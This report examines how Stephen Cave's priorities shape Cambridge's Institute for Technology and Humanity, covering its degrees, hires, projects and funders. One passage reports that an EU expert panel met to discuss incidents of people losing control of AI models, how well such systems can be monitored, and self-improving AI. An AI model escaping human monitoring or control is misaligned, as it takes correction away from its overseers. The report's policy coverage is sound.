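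Cave and Korhonen both wanted the humanities involved. Cave talked mainly about understanding technology and steering it away from disaster, while Korhonen wanted people trained in the humanities and social sciences to help build AI, from basic research to commercial products. She planned master's and doctoral programmes that would teach AI scientists about ethics and industry as well as algorithms.

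Matthew Connelly, the director of CSER, was much more concerned with catastrophe. He thought nuclear war was closer than at any time since the end of the Cold War, and that even a limited exchange between India and Pakistan could release enough soot to cool the planet and cause a global famine. He was planning a history of the end of the world, covering nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements.

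Connelly also argued that secrecy is a risk. He said that people dealing with AI should learn from the early days of nuclear weapons, but that much of that history is still classified. One project he was considering would use machine learning to search declassified documents and test whether many small disclosures together reveal a larger secret. Connelly's use of history is more precise than Cave's broad comparison with the industrial revolution, because he identifies what people need to learn and what prevents them from learning it.

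A month before the launch, Connelly and Huw Price, CFI's founding academic director, had published a letter in *Nature* titled *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (Price and Connelly, 2023). The title is close to the position of the bridging paper, since "as well" implies that long-term risks need attention in addition to present ones.

The directors' aims were compatible but did not form a single programme. A project to bring AI to a thousand languages and a study of nuclear famine need different skills, and either could go ahead without the other. At the launch, Dorian Peters of CFI added another aim, to build psychological well-being into AI design before commercial incentives took over, as she thought they had with social media. She hoped the centres would become more integrated while keeping their different methods, which she called "productive pluralism".

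### Life extension and later statements

Cave's objection to life extension follows the same pattern as his argument about the industrial revolution. He supposes that the technology works, then asks what it would do to institutions designed for a different world. At the launch, he said that if people lived for several more decades, education and career structures could collapse and the planet would suffer. He also thought that an endless life could bring endless boredom. Boredom is a reason not to live forever, but hardly a reason to refuse another twenty healthy years. Schools and careers have already changed as people have come to live longer. The environmental harm is harder to dismiss, though it has to be weighed against the value of the extra years to the people who would live them.

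He returned to the subject in April 2025, in a conversation about technology and leadership. Stewardship Commons' *Stephen Cave on making AI work for us, not against us* (2025) summarises the discussion, which began with intelligence testing and its use in support of eugenics, then moved to job losses, autonomous weapons and the effects of much longer lives on society and the environment. Cave again said that AI brings both opportunities and dangers. Most of the dangers in the summary could arise from people using AI as intended, for example to replace workers or fight wars, and none involves a machine escaping human control.

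## How far does the institute's work follow his priorities?

ITH has delivered most of the degrees it promised in November 2023, but the promised research is much harder to find. Several projects at CFI are close to Cave's interests in how cultures imagine AI and how designers should build it. But Desirable Digitalisation is the only one of the larger recent projects that he clearly leads, and it almost certainly began before the institute opened. The centres' own plans and their funders' interests explain more of the research than his direction does.

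### The new degrees

When the institute launched, the university planned further master's and doctoral programmes on the ethics of technology and on human-centred robotics. CFI already had two master's degrees, so five of the seven degrees the university listed under the institute in September 2026 had been added since the launch.

| Degree | Centre | First students |
|---|---|---|
| MSt in AI Ethics and Society | CFI, with the Institute of Continuing Education | October 2021 |
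| MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms | CFI | 2023–24 or earlier |
| MPhil in Human-Inspired AI | CHIA | October 2025 |
| PhD in Human-Inspired AI | CHIA | October 2025 |
| MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience | CSER | Probably October 2025 |
| PhD in Global Risk and Resilience | CSER | Probably October 2027 |
| PhD in AI and Society | CFI | Probably October 2027 |

Varsity's *University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* gives the date for the MSt. CHIA announced its two degrees in *Launch of our new courses* (August 2024) and had welcomed a second group of students by November 2026. The date for CSER's MPhil is a guess, based on two lecturers in the subject joining CSER in 2025. The last two PhDs are probably new, because the university is taking applications for October 2027 but the Institute for Technology and Humanity leaves them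 off its own list of degrees.

None of the seven has robotics in its title. CHIA's degrees come closest, and the lecturers who were to run them could specialise in robotics or one of several other fields. The promised robotics programme seems to have become, at most, part of a broader one.

The centres have published very little about student numbers. CHIA's first group came from more than 16 countries, which suggests at least 17 students across its MPhil and PhD.

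The institute contributes less to the promised scholarships. The most generous scheme open to its students is the Spärck AI scholarship, which the British government set up with universities. It covers fees and living costs and gives scholars priority for work placements. *Spärck AI scholarship*, a notice from C2D3, the university's data-science centre, lists six participating Cambridge master's degrees, including CFI's and CHIA's MPhils but not CSER's. Connected Cambridge's *Cambridge and DSIT announce prestigious Spärck AI Scholarships* reported that the scheme aims for 100 scholars in its first four years. That averages fewer than three a year at each of the nine universities, so the institute may get none in some years. CFI itself offers up to two partial studentships a year.

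CFI's teaching fits the argument in Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 paper for studying near-term and long-term concerns together. Students can study race, gender and the cultural narratives that influence AI's development, as well as catastrophic risk, the testing of powerful models and the moral status of AI systems, according to CFI's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*. They choose their own essay topics, so one student can write about both kinds of concern. But Claire Benn directs the MPhil, and a centre that employs philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists might well have taught this mix without the paper.

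The doctoral programmes are also where the centres have most clearly agreed to work together. According to the University of Cambridge, students on all three PhDs will share seminars, and those at CFI may sit in on modules from the institute's MPhils if their supervisors agree. This is a modest start, since the modules do not count towards the PhD and two of the three programmes have probably not admitted anyone yet.

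### Six lecturers

In October 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six assistant professors, two for each centre. CHIA appointed Ariel Goldstein, who studies unconscious thought to understand consciousness, and Umang Bhatt, who came from New York University and works on transparent and accountable AI. CSER appointed Charlotte Hammer, a specialist in infectious disease, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies AI's effects on democratic institutions. CFI appointed Lucius Caviola, who works on the psychology of moral decisions and on AI's effects on society, and Dorian Peters, who had been one of its associate directors at the launch.

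Peters, whose field is ethical design, is the closest of the six to Cave's themes. None of them works mainly on stories about AI or on how different cultures imagine it.

Teaching needs explain the choices better. Hammer and Marcoci are both assistant professors in global risk and resilience, the subject of CSER's new MPhil. CHIA had advertised two fixed-term posts to lead its new courses, in a notice circulated by the European AI research network ELLIS.

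### The research promised at the launch

The university said in 2023 that the institute would have major research strands on lessons from Covid-19, misuses of generative AI, and emotion-enhanced AI. None of these appears by name in the institute's later news. That is weak evidence that the work never happened, because the institute lists no news between October 2023 and April 2025, and academics often work on something for years without announcing it.

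Some of its staff work on related subjects. Hammer's research on health security could easily draw on the pandemic, and CFI's teaching covers the dangers of powerful models. Emotion-enhanced AI, which presumably means systems that detect or respond to feelings, is the hardest to match to their work. Peters works on technology and mental health, but studying how a product makes people feel is different from building one that reads their emotions. The strands may have continued under other names or as individual projects, but they have not become prominent institute programmes.

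### Projects close to Cave's interests

Desirable Digitalisation is a partnership between Cambridge and Bonn. Cave leads it with the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel, and Germany's Mercator Foundation funds it, according to CFI's *Desirable Digitalisation*. Researchers on the part of the project about human dignity ask how digital technology changes people's idea of what a human being is, and how past injustices affect today's technology and people's rights. They also work with teams in Asia and Africa.

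Cave told the University of Bonn that understanding how algorithms affect dignity meant looking "beyond the code" to history and political science. He made a similar argument about the word "intelligence" in 2020. However, the project was new while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, so the institute inherited it.

Global AI Narratives is about how people in different cultures see AI, which is also the subject of *Imagining AI*, the book Cave co-edited in 2023. CFI's profile of Cave lists the project as one of his, along with the Atlas of Intelligences, which collects research on intelligence in everything from people to magpies and bacteria. The profile gives no dates or roles for these projects, and its job titles are out of date, so it is a poor guide to what he works on now.

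Other work at CFI is close to his themes, but there is no sign that he took part in it. An unofficial copy of the centre's front page, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, lists a news item on digital immortality from September 2025 and a seminar series on cross-cultural approaches to desirable AI, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026. Judging by their title, the seminars may belong to Desirable Digitalisation. The news item alone does not connect Cave to the research. He has written two books about immortality, but colleagues at a small centre often share interests.

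The largest new project in this group is the Digital Wellbeing Observatory, which CFI launched in June 2026 with a gift from the telecoms company Virgin Media O2. Its researchers will spend five years tracking how the British public uses digital technology, including generative AI, and how this affects its wellbeing, through national surveys and workshops around the country. The team is Eleanor Drage, Dorian Peters and Tomasz Hollanek, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Digital Wellbeing Observatory*.

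The Observatory somewhat resembles the survey of hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal ran in the late 2010s, which asked people once about imagined futures. It should produce better evidence, because it will ask about technology people already use and repeat its surveys to record change. The idea is more likely to have come from Peters than from Cave, since at the launch she had already called for attention to wellbeing in the design of generative AI.

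### Work that belongs to one centre

CHIA's recent work closely follows Korhonen's aims, especially extending AI to many more languages. By November 2026, Elwin Huaman, a research engineer at CHIA, was helping speakers of Quechua, a family of indigenous Andean languages, build language technology on their own terms. Korhonen had just given a keynote on the subject at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. She had also joined a United Nations panel on AI that February.

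CHIA's other executive, Ramit Debnath, helped develop PRISM, which combines AI with the judgement of housing officers to spot risks in social housing. Two local councils are partners in the project, according to CHIA's *New AI Project Helps Councils Identify Social Housing Risks Earlier* (2026). In November 2026 the centre also signed a three-year agreement with a science and policy centre at the California Institute of Technology. The agreement builds on a climate research group the two universities already shared, and CHIA plans student exchanges under it (CHIA, 2026).

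These projects fit Cave's general view that people should steer technology towards human needs, but so would almost any work at a centre for human-inspired AI, which had that purpose before the institute existed.

CFI members' work for the EU is closer to what he asked for at the launch, when he said regulators needed research to support them. In 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to advise on enforcing the AI Act for general-purpose models, the kind chatbots use, and to alert its AI Office to serious risks. Three of them work at CFI: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. Two more, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, are former members, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

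The panel's members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, they met on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models, how well people can monitor such systems, and AI that improves itself. Loss of control was a standard example of a long-term concern when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their 2019 paper on bridging the two sets of concerns. By 2026 it had become serious enough for the EU's advisers to hold a special meeting about actual incidents.

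This is probably the most influential position in AI policy that anyone at the institute holds, but it is only loosely the institute's work. The experts serve for two years in a personal capacity. Ó hÉigeartaigh was already working on AI risk at CSER before Cave came to Cambridge, so his expertise owes little to the institute.

The Institute for Technology and Humanity says it encourages collaboration by "co-locating" its centres. After three years, this has produced shared teaching plans but no prominent joint research project. None of the institute's new projects in 2026 clearly brings two of the centres together. It announced one of them, Digital Ojar, in July without naming a centre in the headline.

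### Who pays for the work

Price describes the Leverhulme grant as CFI's core funding in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a newsletter article for European philosophers of science. The grant was due to end in about October 2026, and it is unclear whether the Leverhulme Trust extended it or what has replaced it.

CFI is evidently not closing. In July 2026 it was recruiting a teaching associate for the MSt, according to Cambridge Network's *Teaching Associate in AI and Society/Ethics*, and it is accepting applications for a PhD that starts in 2027. But the teaching post was temporary cover for up to a year, so it is weak evidence about the centre's long-term finances.

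Most of the other known funding is for particular projects or people. Virgin Media O2 pays for the Observatory, Mercator for Desirable Digitalisation, and UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, for Beryl Pong's fellowship. A core grant lets Cave and Adams start new work without first finding a sponsor for it.

Student fees could fill part of the gap, which may be one reason the institute's teaching has grown faster than its joint research. CSER's case for a permanent director depended on its MPhil. Before launching the degree, CSER assessed the market and found no similar course elsewhere, according to C2D3's call for supervisors, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*.

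CHIA has relied more openly on industry. Google became its first funding partner in October 2023, a month before the institute opened, and Korhonen told Varsity that the company had been with the centre "from the start of our journey". Three years later CHIA was still asking companies and donors to support its research.

### Who sets the agenda

Funders have the clearest influence over individual projects. The best example is the Observatory, whose subject suits its sponsor, Virgin Media O2, very well. The company announced it alongside a manifesto on digital wellbeing, an online quiz about phone habits and recorded calls in which the singer Mel B tells people to put their phones down. According to Virgin Media O2's *UK on track to spend nearly five years on their phones unintentionally* (2026), the company had also commissioned a year-long study of more than 6,000 people, which found that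 36% of phone use had no clear purpose.

That does not mean the company will control the findings. In the foreword to its study, Drage argued that individuals could not solve the problem, which needed "systemic change" in the technology around them. This fits awkwardly with a campaign of quizzes and reminders. A harder test will come if the surveys find that something Virgin Media O2 sells is harmful.

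University policy explains the institute's structure better than its research. According to the University of Cambridge, the School of Arts and Humanities includes the three centres and Cambridge Digital Humanities in its strategy for digital research, and wants them to combine their strengths and build lasting programmes. The strategy covers the effects of digital technology on "individuals, cultures and the environment", which could include nearly any of the centres' projects. The university has affected teaching more clearly. In May 2024, a University of Cambridge course page still listed CFI's MPhil under the Faculty of Philosophy, but the university has since moved the degree to the institute.

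The directors of the centres probably have the most say over everyday research. Each centre runs its own degrees, and CHIA's projects in particular match what Korhonen said she wanted before she became co-director of the institute. Each centre also received two lecturers and has one MPhil and one PhD, with CFI's older MSt the only extra course. Cave would hardly have divided the new posts and courses so evenly if he had wanted to promote his own subjects, although as a former diplomat he might have seen an even split as the best way to keep the three centres together.

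Cave's own centre, CFI, is still by far the largest on the institute's staff list. Of the 27 academics listed in May 2026, 20 belonged to CFI, five to CHIA and two to CSER. The list leaves out Goldstein, Hammer and Marcoci, and it probably undercounts CSER most. Even so, much of the institute's work probably matches Cave's interests simply because so many of its staff work at a centre he has helped to run since 2016. He may have influenced the institute more through the people CFI hired in those years than through his decisions as the institute's director.
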